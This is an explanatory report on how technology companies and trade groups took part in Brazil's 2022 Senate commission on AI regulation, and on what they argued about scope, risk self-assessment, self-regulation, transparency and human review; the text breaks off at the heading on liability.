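# Tech industry submissions and testimony to Brazil's Senate commission of jurists on AI regulation (2022)

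## How the commission took evidence and who spoke for the industry

In 2022 Brazil's Senate asked eighteen jurists to draft a law on artificial intelligence. Their commission, known by its Portuguese initials CJSUBIA, worked from February to December. It held public hearings, invited foreign experts to a seminar and accepted written submissions from anyone. Technology companies and trade groups used all three. The commission's draft became a Senate bill, PL 2338/2023, the following year, so the 2022 hearings and submissions show what the industry wanted before that bill existed.

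### Three pending bills

Three AI bills (*projetos de lei*, or PLs) were already before Congress. Senator Styvenson Valentim had introduced PL 5051/2019, and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo PL 872/2021. The third, PL 21/2020, came from the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, and was much further along. According to *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (García and Venturini, 2024), the Chamber passed it in September 2021 after only three public hearings, under an urgency procedure that lets deputies skip some of the usual steps. The text had ten articles, nearly all of them general principles.

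Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of more than 50 digital rights organisations, objected that Brazil had debated PL 21/2020 for only a few months, after spending four years on its main internet law, the Marco Civil. The coalition also found no concrete tools in the bill for dealing with systems that put people at risk. Raquel Lima Saraiva of the research institute IP.rec later told the commission that the bill contained no sanctions. Business groups viewed the bill much more favourably. In *Contribuições do setor empresarial aos trabalhos da Comissão de Juristas*, Gutierrez and Vainzof (2022) pointed out that 413 deputies from both government and opposition had voted for it, but acknowledged that it could be improved.

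The Senate's president set up the commission on 17 February 2022 to help prepare a single text to replace all three bills, according to the legislative record (Senado Federal, 2022). Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of Brazil's highest courts, was chair. Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília, was rapporteur, the member responsible for the report. That month, more than 50 civil society organisations complained to the Senate's presidency that the commission included no Black or Indigenous jurists. Industry had a milder reservation. The signatories of the joint business statement wanted people from outside the law, with practical experience of AI systems, to advise the commission.

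The commission first met on 30 March with 120 days to finish. In July the Senate's president gave it 120 more, which moved the deadline to 7 December. Members approved their report unanimously on 1 December and submitted it five days later.

### Hearings, seminar and letters

The commission first held hearings, on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May 2022. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) describes twelve panels, with more than fifty speakers and over thirty hours of presentations. The commission chose the speakers and the subjects, which included the definition of AI, bias, civil liability and the question of a regulator. According to García and Venturini, press reports at the time described the hearings partly as a response to the complaint about membership.

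On 9 and 10 June the commission held its international seminar, also by invitation, with seven panels and 26 speakers. Thirteen speakers came from the United States, eleven from Europe, one from Africa and one from Latin America outside Brazil.

Anyone could submit written evidence. On 9 May the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, asked for more time in its *Solicitação de Prorrogação do Prazo de Consulta Pública* (2022). The commission extended the deadline to 10 June in a notice that gives no reason (Senado Federal, 2022). The final report's timeline dates every submission on or before 10 June and does not show how the commission treated late ones. The report gives a total of 102 documents in its text but lists 103 in its appendix.

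On 18 May, five days after the last hearing, the commission split into five working groups to begin drafting. They covered concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk classification and impact assessment, innovation, and supervision. The joint business statement and the main submission from ABES, the software companies' trade group, did not arrive until 10 June. But the commission still had almost six months left, and Senate staff compiled the submissions into a briefing note for its members, so the late letters could still have influenced the draft.

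### How large a share the private sector had

García and Venturini, who work at the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, counted the participants by sector. For the written submissions, they used the labels Senate staff had assigned: government, academia, private sector, civil society and individual. The Senate had published no labels for the speakers, so the researchers assigned them based on each speaker's listed affiliation. They then sorted all the participants again by the interests they represented, which separated trade groups from companies.

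| Route | Coded entries | Private sector | Academia | Civil society | Trade groups / companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written submissions | 105 | 37 (35%) | 13 | 19 | 32 / 5 |
| Hearings | 63 | 19 (30%) | 26 | 13 | 7 / 12 |
| Seminar | 26 | 5 (19%) | 11 | 6 | 1 / 4 |

The totals for the first two routes are slightly too high because García and Venturini counted participants once for each sector they belonged to. A speaker from both a university and a civil society organisation therefore appears twice, and 61 speakers became 63 entries. The Senate's lists for the four days name only 60 speakers, because they show six in the last panel where the researchers have seven. Among the written submissions, three carry two labels in the Senate's list: one from a World Economic Forum centre with government partners, one that IP.rec wrote with a university centre, and one from Brasscom, because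 that trade group also has universities among its members. Counting these three twice would turn 103 submissions into 106 entries, but the researchers have 105, so they must have treated one of the three differently.

The published split between trade groups and companies is a bigger problem. It holds up well enough for the written submissions, but for the hearings it shows twelve company speakers and seven from trade groups, which doesn't match the Senate's lists of speakers. At least nine people appeared under the name of a trade group, or eleven counting Zetta and the competition institute IBRAC, both of which filed submissions with corporate members attached. Only four people spoke for a technology company, and one of them also represented a trade group. The other private sector speakers seem to have been lawyers and a hospital's legal director. The seminar row has a similar error. It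 shows four companies and one trade group, but IBM was the only company on the programme and two trade groups had speakers. The researchers may have coded some people by employer, or the two labels may have been swapped. Either way, their finding that trade groups accounted for 40 of the private sector's 61 entries probably understates how much of the industry's case was made through trade groups.

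The commission chose who spoke at the hearings, so the private sector's 30% share there reflects the commission's own idea of a balanced panel. The 35% share of written submissions reflects who had the time and staff to write. García and Venturini read it as a sign of the private sector's greater resources, though they admit they have no direct data on those. Their guess is reasonable, given that they found no submission from a trade union and that four of the nineteen from civil society came from the same coalition. The researchers were close to the process, as Venturini spoke at the hearing on bias and Derechos Digitales filed a submission. However, their written totals can be checked against the Senate's list, and a recount comes within one submission of their private sector figure.

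"Private sector" is also a much wider category than the technology industry. The 37 entries include banks, insurers, diagnostic laboratories, advertisers and broadcasters. They also include film studios, music publishers and book publishers, which wanted the commission to drop or narrow the clause in PL 21/2020 that let developers train AI on copyrighted works. BSA, a trade group for large software companies, wanted a copyright exception for such training. ABES and the Motion Picture Association each appear twice in the list. The count also leaves out several law firms, which Senate staff filed under "individual", and García and Venturini noticed that most of the "individuals" belonged to an institution. So although 37 is a fair count of the filings the Senate labelled private sector, it is a poor measure of how many technology companies contributed.

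### The speakers

Two Brazilian trade groups were the first to speak for the industry, in April. Loren Spíndola of ABES spoke on the first panel, about what a law should cover, and Sergio Paulo Gallindo, executive president of Brasscom, spoke the next day about the experience of different sectors. ABES said it had about 2,000 member companies, 77% of them micro or small, in the cover letter to its written submission, *Contribuições para a regulação de Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2022). Brasscom represents information technology and telecommunications companies, and its members in the Senate's list include Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Huawei. The list doesn't give ABES's members, so ABES can't safely be treated as speaking for any particular multinational.

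Other trade groups also spoke on 29 April. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 3ª Reunião Ordinária Remota da CJSUBIA* (2022), the official record of that day's speakers, lists two people from P&D Brasil, a group for Brazilian technology developers, and one each from the bank federation Febraban and the industry confederation CNI. Samanta Oliveira spoke in two capacities, as leader of the data protection committee of ABO2O, a trade group for online services that deliver something offline, and as data protection officer in Brazil for the online marketplace Mercado Livre. The record also shows that the sector labels overlap, since one of the professors, João Paulo Cândia Veiga, appeared for a University of São Paulo AI centre that has IBM's name in its title.

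Speakers from the large American platforms testified in May. Fernanda Viégas of Google spoke on 12 May, on a panel about the security, accuracy and transparency of AI systems. Renato Leite Monteiro spoke later that day on rights and duties. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 4ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial da CJSUBIA* (2022) lists him with two affiliations, Twitter and Data Privacy Brasil. On 13 May, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 5ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial da CJSUBIA* (2022), Norberto Andrade of Meta joined the panel on codes of ethics, impact assessments and sandboxes (supervised trials of new technology). Bruno Magrani represented Zetta on the same panel. Zetta's members are mostly financial technology companies such as Nubank.

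Andriei Gutierrez and Rony Vainzof also spoke on 13 May, about how the state should supervise AI. Gutierrez represented camara-e.net, a digital economy trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Facebook. Vainzof represented Fecomercio, the São Paulo federation of commerce. Four weeks later they sent the commission the joint business statement. By then Gutierrez was signing for ABES, and he wrote from his address at the technology company Kyndryl, where he was director of government affairs for Brazil and Latin America. Vainzof's address was at the law firm Opice Blum. Because the same few people had ties to several organisations, a list of organisations overstates how many people spoke for the industry.

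The industry's speakers at the June seminar came from abroad. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 8ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial da CJSUBIA* (2022) lists Christina Montgomery of IBM, Christian Troncoso of BSA and Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). Bojana Bellamy had spoken the day before for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a policy organisation. Senate staff classified the centre as private sector when it submitted its own text.

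### Who signed the written submissions

Eighteen trade groups and similar bodies signed the joint business statement, and most of them had little to do with making AI. Five came from technology and online services:

- ABES
- ABO2O
- ALAI, the Latin American internet association
- Amobitec, for mobility and technology companies
- I2AI, an international AI association

Four signatories represented hospitals, health plans and dental plans, two represented pension funds, and one represented credit bureaus. Groups representing shopkeepers, private universities and communication agencies also signed, as did the São Paulo federation of commerce, an institute for business law and ethics, and a competitiveness movement. Many of these are better described as users of AI than as its developers, so the statement had broader backing than one from software companies alone. According to its cover letter,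 many signatories had also written separately. The Senate's list includes separate submissions from four of them: ABES, ABO2O, ALAI and Fecomercio.

Brasscom, camara-e.net and ABRANET, the Brazilian internet association, did not sign the joint statement and instead filed their own texts. ABRANET had no speaker at the hearings, and the Senate's list doesn't name ABRANET's members.

The final report lists only three technology companies that made written submissions in their own names: Microsoft, the chip designer Qualcomm and the telephone operator TIM. Google, Meta, Twitter and Mercado Livre each sent a speaker but filed no submissions of their own. García and Venturini mention IBM alongside Microsoft as an author of written submissions, but it isn't on the list. They may have been thinking of the trade groups.

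| Company | Speaker | Own submission | Trade groups and institutes that filed and list it as a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Viégas (hearing) | No | ALAI, ITI, camara-e.net |
| Meta | Andrade (hearing) | No | ALAI, ITI, camara-e.net, Brasscom, IBRAC |
| Microsoft | None | Yes | BSA, ITI, Brasscom |
| IBM | Montgomery (seminar) | No | BSA, ITI, Brasscom |
| Amazon | None | No | ALAI, ITI, camara-e.net, Brasscom, IBRAC, BSA (as Amazon Web Services) |
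| Twitter | Monteiro (hearing) | No | ALAI, ITI, camara-e.net |

These memberships come from the list that Senate staff attached to the 2022 report, so they fit the period. Several entries end in "etc.", so a company missing from one may still have belonged, as with Google, which is not among the names given for Brasscom. ALAI also signed the joint business statement, which links its members to that text indirectly. The most extreme case is Amazon, which had no speaker and sent no letter, although six organisations that count it as a member filed submissions and the joint statement is a seventh text linked to it. A member does not necessarily agree with every line of a trade group's text, which is a compromise among its members. Only Microsoft, Qualcomm and TIM submitted written positions that can be attributed to the companies themselves.

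## What the industry asked for on scope, risk and self-regulation

The trade groups broadly agreed that the law should be short, with general principles and few binding duties, and should leave most of the detail to companies and existing regulators. Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a Senate staff summary of the written submissions, reports that most private sector contributors praised this approach. The groups agreed much less on which software the law should cover and on who should decide that a system is high-risk.

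### The case for waiting

Brasscom's *Considerações sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2022) argues in detail for regulating late. Ex ante rules set duties before any harm occurs, while ex post rules respond to a market failure that has already appeared. Brasscom argued that ex ante rules rest on forecasts and that the regulator's own biases and interests can shape them. It said such rules tend to be rigid, because nobody yet knows what needs regulating or how strictly, and may not fit the facts once those emerge. They may also suit one sector and ignore the rest. Brasscom thought the danger was greater with AI because the technology was still developing, so early rules could prove useless or stifle it.

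Brasscom asked the commission for a full impact assessment, including an economic one, in line with Brazil's 2019 Economic Freedom Law. The study would identify the market failure that the AI law was meant to fix and check whether the law might create new ones. The only economic estimate in Brasscom's text was a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to global output by 2030, including $0.5 trillion in Latin America. The forecast did not estimate the cost of regulation.

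The joint business statement from Gutierrez and Vainzof went further and asked for mandatory impact studies by the regulators themselves. It listed costs to organisations and effects on their competitiveness and Brazil's capacity to innovate as subjects for study, but not harm to people affected by AI. Elsewhere, the signatories accepted that the state must protect fundamental rights.

The signatories also wanted minimal intervention, with the state making specific rules and carrying out inspections only where absolutely necessary, and regulators favouring self-regulation "by default". They again cited timing, writing that AI was at its dawn and that even richer markets expected years of debate before settling on detailed rules. They warned that a restrictive law could put off foreign investors and keep Brazilian companies out of the most valuable parts of global supply chains, but gave no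 figures.

Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, had already told the commission on 28 April that AI was causing harm. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the transcript of that hearing, records his examples, which included biased hiring, unfair credit decisions, mistaken identification of vulnerable groups and the manipulation of children. He compared AI with medicines, which companies cannot sell until they meet regulatory standards. If he was right about these harms, the evidence Brasscom wanted to wait for already existed for some uses, and even an ex post approach would have allowed rules on those uses. But Almeida was also uneasy about how fast Brazil was moving, and he asked whether this was the moment to legislate at all.

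### Self-regulation at the base of a pyramid

Brasscom presented its preferred model, responsive regulation, as a middle way between regulation and deregulation. It described the model as a pyramid, with self-regulation at the base covering most situations. At the top are direct state commands, backed by warnings, fines and other sanctions, for cases that strictly need them. Brasscom said Brazil's telecommunications and electricity regulators, Anatel and ANEEL, were already adopting the model.

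The association govDADOS (2022) also supported responsive regulation, which its submission traced to a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. Under their theory, how far the state intervenes depends on how a company behaves. A company that follows the rules stays at the base of a pyramid and manages its own risks. One that keeps breaking them moves up through warning letters and civil or criminal liability, and may finally lose its licence. The association considered the two ends of the pyramid straightforward but found the middle, where regulator and company negotiate, harder.

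For that reason govDADOS listed several things that had to exist first:

- bodies able to act
- defined ways of settling cases by agreement
- a procedure for monitoring companies' commitments and repeated breaches
- a legal, economic and social justification for each step up
- a decision on how much of the enforcement process to make public

This model is more demanding than Brasscom's, which assigned most situations to self-regulation from the outset. The theory, as govDADOS described it, needs rules even for companies at the base, because without them a company could not commit a violation that would justify moving it up. So govDADOS wanted risk levels like those in the European Commission's proposed AI Act, a regulated form of algorithmic impact assessment, and a law that did more than state principles.

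Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) made a related point about PL 21/2020, the bill that most business groups liked. It argued that inspection presupposes obligations and sanctions, so an inspector would have nothing to inspect under a law made up only of principles. This objection applies only partly to the joint statement. Its signatories wanted a law of principles as the starting point and voluntary standards for lower-risk systems, but they accepted procedural duties for high-risk systems and state powers to punish breaches. The coalition sent its text on 30 June, 20 days after the main business submissions, and Senate staff summarised it in their briefing note along with the others.

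Speakers on the industry's side sounded more moderate at the hearings. The Senate's final report quotes Loren Spíndola of ABES, who asked on 28 April for a combination of self-regulation and government action. The same day, the lawyer Ana Paula Bialer said she wanted incentives for self-regulation, with some direct state control if it failed. On 13 May, Rony Vainzof of Fecomercio recommended sector codes of conduct and "regulated self-regulation" alongside rules graded by risk.

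None of the three asked for self-regulation alone, so Almeida, the researcher Alexandre Pacheco da Silva and Paloma Mendes of govDADOS were rejecting a somewhat stronger position when they told the commission that self-regulation could not be enough. The two sides disagreed mainly about when the state should step in. Bialer would bring in state control after self-regulation had failed, while Almeida wanted rules that anticipated harm.

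### Which software counts as AI

PL 21/2020 defined an AI system as one that can learn to perceive and interpret its surroundings and then make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It gave examples of techniques but left the list open. It excluded automation that runs only on preset instructions and cannot learn.

Brasscom warned that too broad a definition could cover all contemporary software. According to Senado Federal's briefing note, ABES feared that without the exclusion the law might even reach formulas in spreadsheets. Brasscom argued that traditional software does the same thing whenever the circumstances are the same, while systems that learn from data are harder to predict. It thought the important risks were more likely to come from those systems.

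Brasscom recommended the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which describes an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It adds that such systems operate with varying degrees of autonomy. The definition doesn't mention learning, so it arguably covers a program with one fixed rule, such as refusing a loan to anyone below a certain income. Nearly all the limits on its scope would therefore have to come from the exclusion for automation, for which Brasscom offered no draft text. ITI, the American trade group whose Courtney Lang spoke at the June seminar, similarly supported the OECD definition but wanted the law to focus on software that learns.

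Predictability is also a weak guide to harm, since a fixed rule that rejects every applicant with a career gap is predictable but can still do harm. Two academic contributors, the ethics society AIRES and the university PUCRS, objected that PL 21/2020 excluded systems that do not learn, including the chess computer Deep Blue. Almeida told the commission that the law would leave dangerous loopholes without a broad definition. Like industry, however, the civil society research institute IRIS wanted automation left out.

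Business groups disagreed on how to define AI. Febraban, the bank federation, thought the definition in PL 21/2020 was too broad. Fecomercio and the São Paulo industry federation FIESP preferred a generic definition that later rules could refine for each sector, and ALAI warned against prescriptive technical detail. ABES, ALAI and Fecomercio all signed the joint statement, which describes AI as technologies that learn, extract patterns and make predictions, recommendations and classifications.

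ABRANET's *Tomada de subsídios sobre inteligência artificial para a Comissão de Juristas* (2022) was mainly concerned with uncertainty. A company building a product needs to know whether the law covers it, and an open list of techniques leaves that unclear. ABRANET therefore proposed a closed list in an annex, as in the European proposal. It also called for a narrow definition, but its list included systems based on logic and stored knowledge, as well as statistical and search methods. This was broad enough to cover much of the rule-based software that Brasscom wanted to exclude.

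On 28 April, Fabro Steibel of the research institute ITS had also recommended an annex, though he wanted Brazil to adapt the list to its own software industry. Coalizão Direitos na Rede found the phrase "learn to perceive and interpret" too vague to be useful and suggested the commission first ask whether the law needed a definition at all.

### How a company would grade its own system

Brasscom wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems and to contain no list of high-risk uses. It argued that risk depends on context, so the organisation concerned should grade it. It distinguished "human-facing" systems, such as facial recognition, recommendation and hiring tools, from systems that analyse the weather or look for factory defects, which usually involve no personal data and pose less risk. It also wanted the law to state that low-risk uses were outside its scope. Brasscom's examples included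 network security, predicting customer complaints and detecting fraud, although a mistaken fraud alert can leave someone unable to use their bank account.

For the remaining systems, Brasscom outlined a process with four stages:

1. The company makes a short pre-assessment against general criteria in the law. If there is obviously very little risk, it stops there.
2. Otherwise it carries out a full assessment. This covers the severity, likelihood and scale of possible harm, how far humans take part in the decision, the expected benefits, and the cost of not using AI.
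3. It adopts safeguards, such as better training data.
4. It checks what risk remains. If that is low, the company may treat the system as falling outside the law's criteria.

Brasscom also said that an AI system should be judged against the existing human process, where there is one, and should not have to be perfect.

In an invented example, a retailer uses software to sort CVs from 2,000 qualified women and 2,000 qualified men. Hiring tools are human-facing, so the pre-assessment should lead to a full assessment. The company finds that the software rejects 300 women (15%) and 200 men (10%). After retraining on better data, it rejects 240 women (12%) and still 200 men. The company's human recruiters used to reject 320 women and 200 men. The gap between the number of women and men rejected was therefore 120 under the recruiters, 100 with the first version of the software and 40 after retraining.

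The retailer can now record a real improvement, grade the remaining risk as low on its own judgement alone, and conclude that the law does not apply, even though forty more women than men still lose their chance in each round of hiring.

There are good reasons to give companies a large part in this work. They know their systems and data better than a regulator does, and no regulator could examine every CV tool in Brazil. A fixed list can catch harmless products and miss dangerous new ones. Brasscom also argued that companies would invest more in safeguards if this reduced their regulatory burden, and in the example the retraining did help.

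The company could also gain the same exemption by grading its system too generously. It could skip the retraining and describe a gap of 100 as acceptable because the recruiters were worse. A rejected applicant sees only one rejection and cannot compare the rates for women and men. Brasscom asked companies to document their assessments but did not propose that they publish them or file them with a regulator. An outside certifier might spot the problem, but certification would be voluntary. Once the system was exempt, the law would not require the retailer to check it again after changing the software. Self-assessment could avoid this flaw if a low risk grade reduced the company's duties but left the system open to inspection.

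Brasscom was also unclear about how much benefits should count. It wrote that benefits should not directly affect a system's risk class, yet it included them in the assessment that decides whether the system is covered. Elsewhere it argued that even a use with "unacceptable" risk should be barred only if a concrete assessment found that the benefits did not offset or mitigate the risks.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, by contrast, wanted the law to ban facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring, and to let a regulator add more uses later. It argued that the harm from such uses is hard to avoid, mitigate or compensate. For other systems, it described two ways of grading risk but didn't choose between them. The prescriptive approach fixes high-risk sectors and uses in advance, while the procedural approach works through questions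 about each system. The coalition took this distinction from a 2021 paper co-written by Norberto Andrade, who spoke for Meta at the hearing on 13 May.

The coalition did want impact assessments, but much more open ones. Companies would carry them out at the start of design, after development, after any substantial change, before use and then periodically. Affected groups would take part from the beginning, and the public could read the results, subject to trade secrets. The coalition warned that without outside scrutiny, the paperwork would just create a technocracy. In the retailer's case, a women's organisation could have asked about the rejection rates before the software went into use. Assessments like these would take time and money, and ABRANET urged caution about mandatory impact reports because it feared they would burden innovation.

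### Who else might decide

The joint statement differed from Brasscom's proposal on who grades the risk. Its signatories also opposed detailed risk criteria in the law, but they wanted general markers that sector regulators would apply in their own fields. They called this an ex post definition of risk, but they used the term differently from Brasscom. They meant that regulators would judge risk in context after the law was in force, whether or not any harm had occurred. As in Brasscom's method, the assessment would take account of a company's safeguards. In sectors that have a regulator, this would provide the outside check that the retailer in the example never faced. But hiring happens in every sector, so it isn't clear who would check a shop's CV tool.

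ABES (2022), in a post about its submission, listed eight priorities: encouraging AI development and adoption, legal certainty, regulation of uses, regulation by risk, correct allocation of duties and liability, guidelines, governance, and compliance with existing law. Spíndola said the guidelines would let the competent authorities regulate particular uses in context, if necessary. This position is closer to the joint statement's than to Brasscom's.

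ABRANET also wanted case-by-case grading, but insisted on very clear criteria so companies could predict the outcome. It wanted compliance costs to reflect the level of risk and the company's size, since small and medium-sized firms make up about 99% of Brazilian businesses.

| Contributor | What counts as AI | Who grades the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brasscom | OECD wording, without automation | The company |
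| Joint statement (Gutierrez and Vainzof) | Technologies that learn and find patterns | Sector regulators |
| ABES | A flexible but precise definition, without automation | Competent authorities regulate uses in context |
| ABRANET | Software built with techniques on a closed list | Case by case, no grader named |

On 13 May, Andriei Gutierrez suggested that a government committee might classify the categories of risk and regulatory agencies might apply them, according to the Senado Federal's final report. João Paulo Cândia Veiga, who appeared for the University of São Paulo's AI centre on 29 April, wanted a forum where companies and authorities would work out the categories together. Both ideas gave public bodies a role in grading risk, which Brasscom's written method left to companies.

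### Codes, certificates and sandboxes

Brasscom looked mainly to international standards and independent certification to supply the detail that a short law would leave out. A certifier would check a company's practices and issue a certificate, which the company could show to authorities and customers. Brasscom wanted Brazil to accept certificates from any internationally recognised body, and suggested that public purchasing should favour companies with good practices. It expected certification to be quick, but the AI-specific guidance it cited was unfinished, so certifiers would have had little settled material to test companies against. Two standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC were still drafts in June 2022, as was the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST.

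The joint statement proposed a larger role for the state. The law would set minimum governance standards, self-regulatory bodies would turn them into codes of conduct for each sector, and the sector authorities could then recognise the codes. The state could also recognise certification bodies. A regulator could refuse to recognise a weak code, which it could not do under a purely private arrangement. govDADOS accepted incentives too, noting that responsive regulation can reward companies for doing more than the law requires.

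The joint statement also asked for regulatory sandboxes. IP.rec and a research centre at the Fundação Getulio Vargas pointed out that Brazil's 2021 law on startups already provided for them. In a sandbox, an authority can relax or suspend some rules during a trial, so the two institutions thought that test versions of AI products might escape the strict liability that consumer law normally imposes. This would benefit companies considerably, but customers harmed during a trial could find it harder to get compensation.

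## What the industry asked for on transparency, liability and the regulator

The trade groups also tried to shape the liability rules that would determine whether those customers could recover their losses. They wanted few new duties to explain AI systems or have people check them, and they opposed a central AI regulator. Much of their case was that Brazil already had enough law. ABRANET argued that where an existing rule applied to AI, a new one would be unnecessary and could hold the technology back.

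### What people could already demand

ABRANET's first example was article 20 of the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law. The article lets people request a review of decisions affecting their interests that a company made solely by automated processing of their personal data. It names credit scoring and consumer profiling among these decisions. People can also ask for the criteria and procedures behind a decision, although the company may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the national data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

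The Federal Senate's transcript of the 12 May hearing shows that this left several gaps. Victor Marcel Pinheiro, a member of the commission, questioned the word "solely", asking whether the right should extend to systems that decisively influence a decision without making it alone. Another member, Filipe Medon, asked whether the AI law should require a person to carry out the review. The LGPD doesn't specify who or what must do so, because the president had vetoed a paragraph on this.

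Alexandre Pacheco da Silva, a law professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, found a third gap. The information a company must provide under article 20 doesn't include whether it tested the system or tried to reduce bias. If companies keep no such records, or all keep different ones, the authority's auditors have little to examine.

### How much to explain

Brasscom called transparency a means of helping people understand automated processes and make decisions about them. Depending on who is asking, it said, this could require a detailed account of one decision or a general description of the system. It warned that disclosing source code may do little to explain why a system reached a decision and could help people abuse the system. But its statement of principles also let providers choose their own transparency measures, and so decide how much to explain.

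ABES and the other signatories of the joint business statement called explainability a good business practice. Gutierrez and Vainzof urged great caution about making it a legal principle before anyone could define its extent. They worried that a vague duty would apply to every AI system and might rule out harmless ones whose workings nobody can explain in detail. They preferred the transparency clause in PL 21/2020, which gave people a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system, who operated it and, where there was a significant risk to fundamental rights, the general criteria it followed.

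The concern about harmless systems is reasonable, but it is a better argument for limiting the duty to high-risk uses than for postponing it. Postponement could also last indefinitely, because companies had no deadline for agreeing what an explanation should contain. In the meantime, a person refused a loan would have only article 20 to rely on.

Renato Leite Monteiro of Twitter disagreed with the signatories, telling the commission that Brazilians already had a right to explanation, which he derived from the LGPD as a whole and from constitutional principles. He defined it as a right to enough intelligible information to understand the logic and criteria of an automated process, so that people could challenge the result. The right did not cover source code, he said, and companies could still protect trade secrets, a term he had counted in 14 passages of the LGPD. He saw putting the right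 into practice as the unsolved problem.

Monteiro said that much of this came from his doctoral research, so some of it may not be company policy. It may still have influenced the industry's written case. Four weeks later, Brasscom described the purpose of transparency in almost exactly the words he had used for explainability, and cited the same three-part model by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Brasscom did not repeat his claim that people had a right to an explanation.

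### What Google told the commission

Fernanda Viégas, a principal scientist at Google and a professor of computer science at Harvard, spent most of her time on 12 May explaining the technology. She said programmers had tools for probing their models, so machine learning was not a complete black box. Researchers could often explain a single result, she said, but still struggled to explain a whole system. She also said full transparency did not work, because otherwise the experts who build these systems would already fully understand them.

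She mainly argued that explanations must suit their audience. Specialists can use mathematical ones, professionals need the concepts of their own field, and everyone else needs plain language. She gave two examples from Google.

The first was a flight search service that could predict ticket prices very accurately, but users ignored the predictions. The team began by telling them only that it was a good day to buy, which sounded like a sales pitch. It then tried what Viégas called radical transparency, telling users, for instance, that there was a 75% chance of the price rising by $17 within five days. People found this confusing and stressful. The team succeeded with a chart that showed where the current price fell within the usual range for that route and how the price had changed over time.

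In the second example, pathologists distrusted a model that detected cancer in images of tissue. A reported 91.27% chance of cancer gave them no reason to believe the model. They wanted to compare their patient with similar cases that had, say, more fused glands. Viégas's team found patterns inside the model that corresponded to such medical concepts and let the doctors search by them. She said this helped them trust the system neither too much nor too little.

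These examples support Brasscom's view that more information isn't always better, although Viégas gave no figures for either example. They are less useful as a guide to legal rights. The price chart helps a traveller decide whether to buy without showing how the forecast works, but someone refused a loan needs to know which facts counted against them and whether those facts were correct.

Viégas said that people reuse models and datasets from project to project with almost no documentation of their contents, biases and limits, and that regulation could help a lot with this. Google already had a format for such documentation, called Model Cards. She did not say whether the law should make documentation compulsory. In the later discussion, she suggested incentives for companies to share what had worked in reducing harm, and for methods that involve people from outside technology. She took no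 position on liability, a right to explanation or a regulator. She said she agreed with everything the other speakers had said, but this was probably courtesy, as they had asked for quite different things.

Pacheco wanted to require records of the models used, the training data, the tests and the results. To protect trade secrets, he proposed that companies give an authority only a general description of the system, but a detailed account of what they had done to prevent harm. He feared that a promise of confidentiality would not protect a company if a full technical file leaked. His proposal should have met much of the industry's concern, including ABRANET's request that inspectors take trade secrets into account.

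But records held by an authority don't by themselves help the person affected. Nina da Hora, a computer scientist on the same panel, supported Model Cards but said the general public would not understand them. Diego Machado of the Federal University of Viçosa wanted people to be able to contest whole systems as well as single decisions. He said the Dutch government had used machine learning to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and some families had received demands for more than €100,000. A São Paulo court had blocked facial recognition in the metro, partly because the operator had provided so little information about it.

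### Bias and human review

Brasscom accepted that bias was a serious problem, but said it should not be "demonised". Human decisions are also prejudiced, often unconsciously, and Brasscom thought that better data and automated checks could make software fairer. This argument has some merit, because a company can run thousands of test cases through a hiring program, which it can't do with a recruiter.

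No technology company spoke on the panel about bias. One panelist, the law professor Silvio Almeida, explained why accurate data may not be enough to prevent discrimination. He described an American case from the 1970s in which an electricity company used intelligence tests to decide promotions. The tests looked neutral, but they rewarded knowledge taught in schools that only white pupils had been able to attend. The US Supreme Court found indirect discrimination. Almeida wanted developers to be required to show what they had done to prevent such effects.

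Bianca Kremer of the feminist digital rights organisation Coding Rights cited a system that the Argentine province of Salta began testing in 2015 with Microsoft, a Brasscom member. It was meant to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. She said it held data on more than 12,000 girls and young women, including their ethnicity, their neighbourhood and whether they had hot water at home. The promised accuracy was 86%, but researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found gross statistical errors and inflated results.

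The Brazilian city of Campina Grande later tried the system, and the ministry responsible told Coding Rights it had no information on margins of error. Kremer objected that the data covered only girls in social programmes and left out boys, men and richer families, who are also involved in teenage pregnancy. More accurate records about the same girls would not have fixed that. She thought governments should first ask whether such a system should exist. Microsoft had no speaker at the hearings to respond.

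Brasscom opposed a general requirement for people to supervise AI systems. It said supervision would add needless cost to simple tools, such as software that reads water meters. It also said that people could not keep up with very complex systems, and that a human supervisor might create a false sense of safety while bad data continued to produce bad results. Brasscom wanted the law to encourage companies to check their systems' decisions without prescribing how.

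The water meter example is convincing. The argument about complex systems is weaker, because a system that nobody can follow may also do serious harm. If people can't supervise it usefully, that could equally be a reason to restrict its use.

Brasscom also proposed a fallback in case the commission still wanted human review of automated decisions that involve no personal data and so fall outside article 20. It asked the commission to limit the duty to high-risk cases, and to require an explanation of how the decision was made instead of a review of the individual decision.

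Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales described how Brazil used an algorithm during the pandemic to decide who received emergency aid. A study by the research centre InternetLab, which Derechos Digitales supported, found that there was no human review and no administrative appeal. So many rejected applicants went to court that they overloaded it. The study also found that outdated databases and registration errors had excluded people. An explanation could have told these people that their records were wrong, but they would still have needed someone to change the decision.

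Bruno Miragem, a consumer law specialist at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, gave industry some support on the practical limits of review. He told the commission that nobody could review every automated decision, and suggested a stronger duty of review where the possible harm was more serious. For other cases, he thought people might be able to request an audit of the whole system. Brasscom's proposal, by contrast, would have denied individual review even in the most serious cases it covered.

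### Who pays for harm
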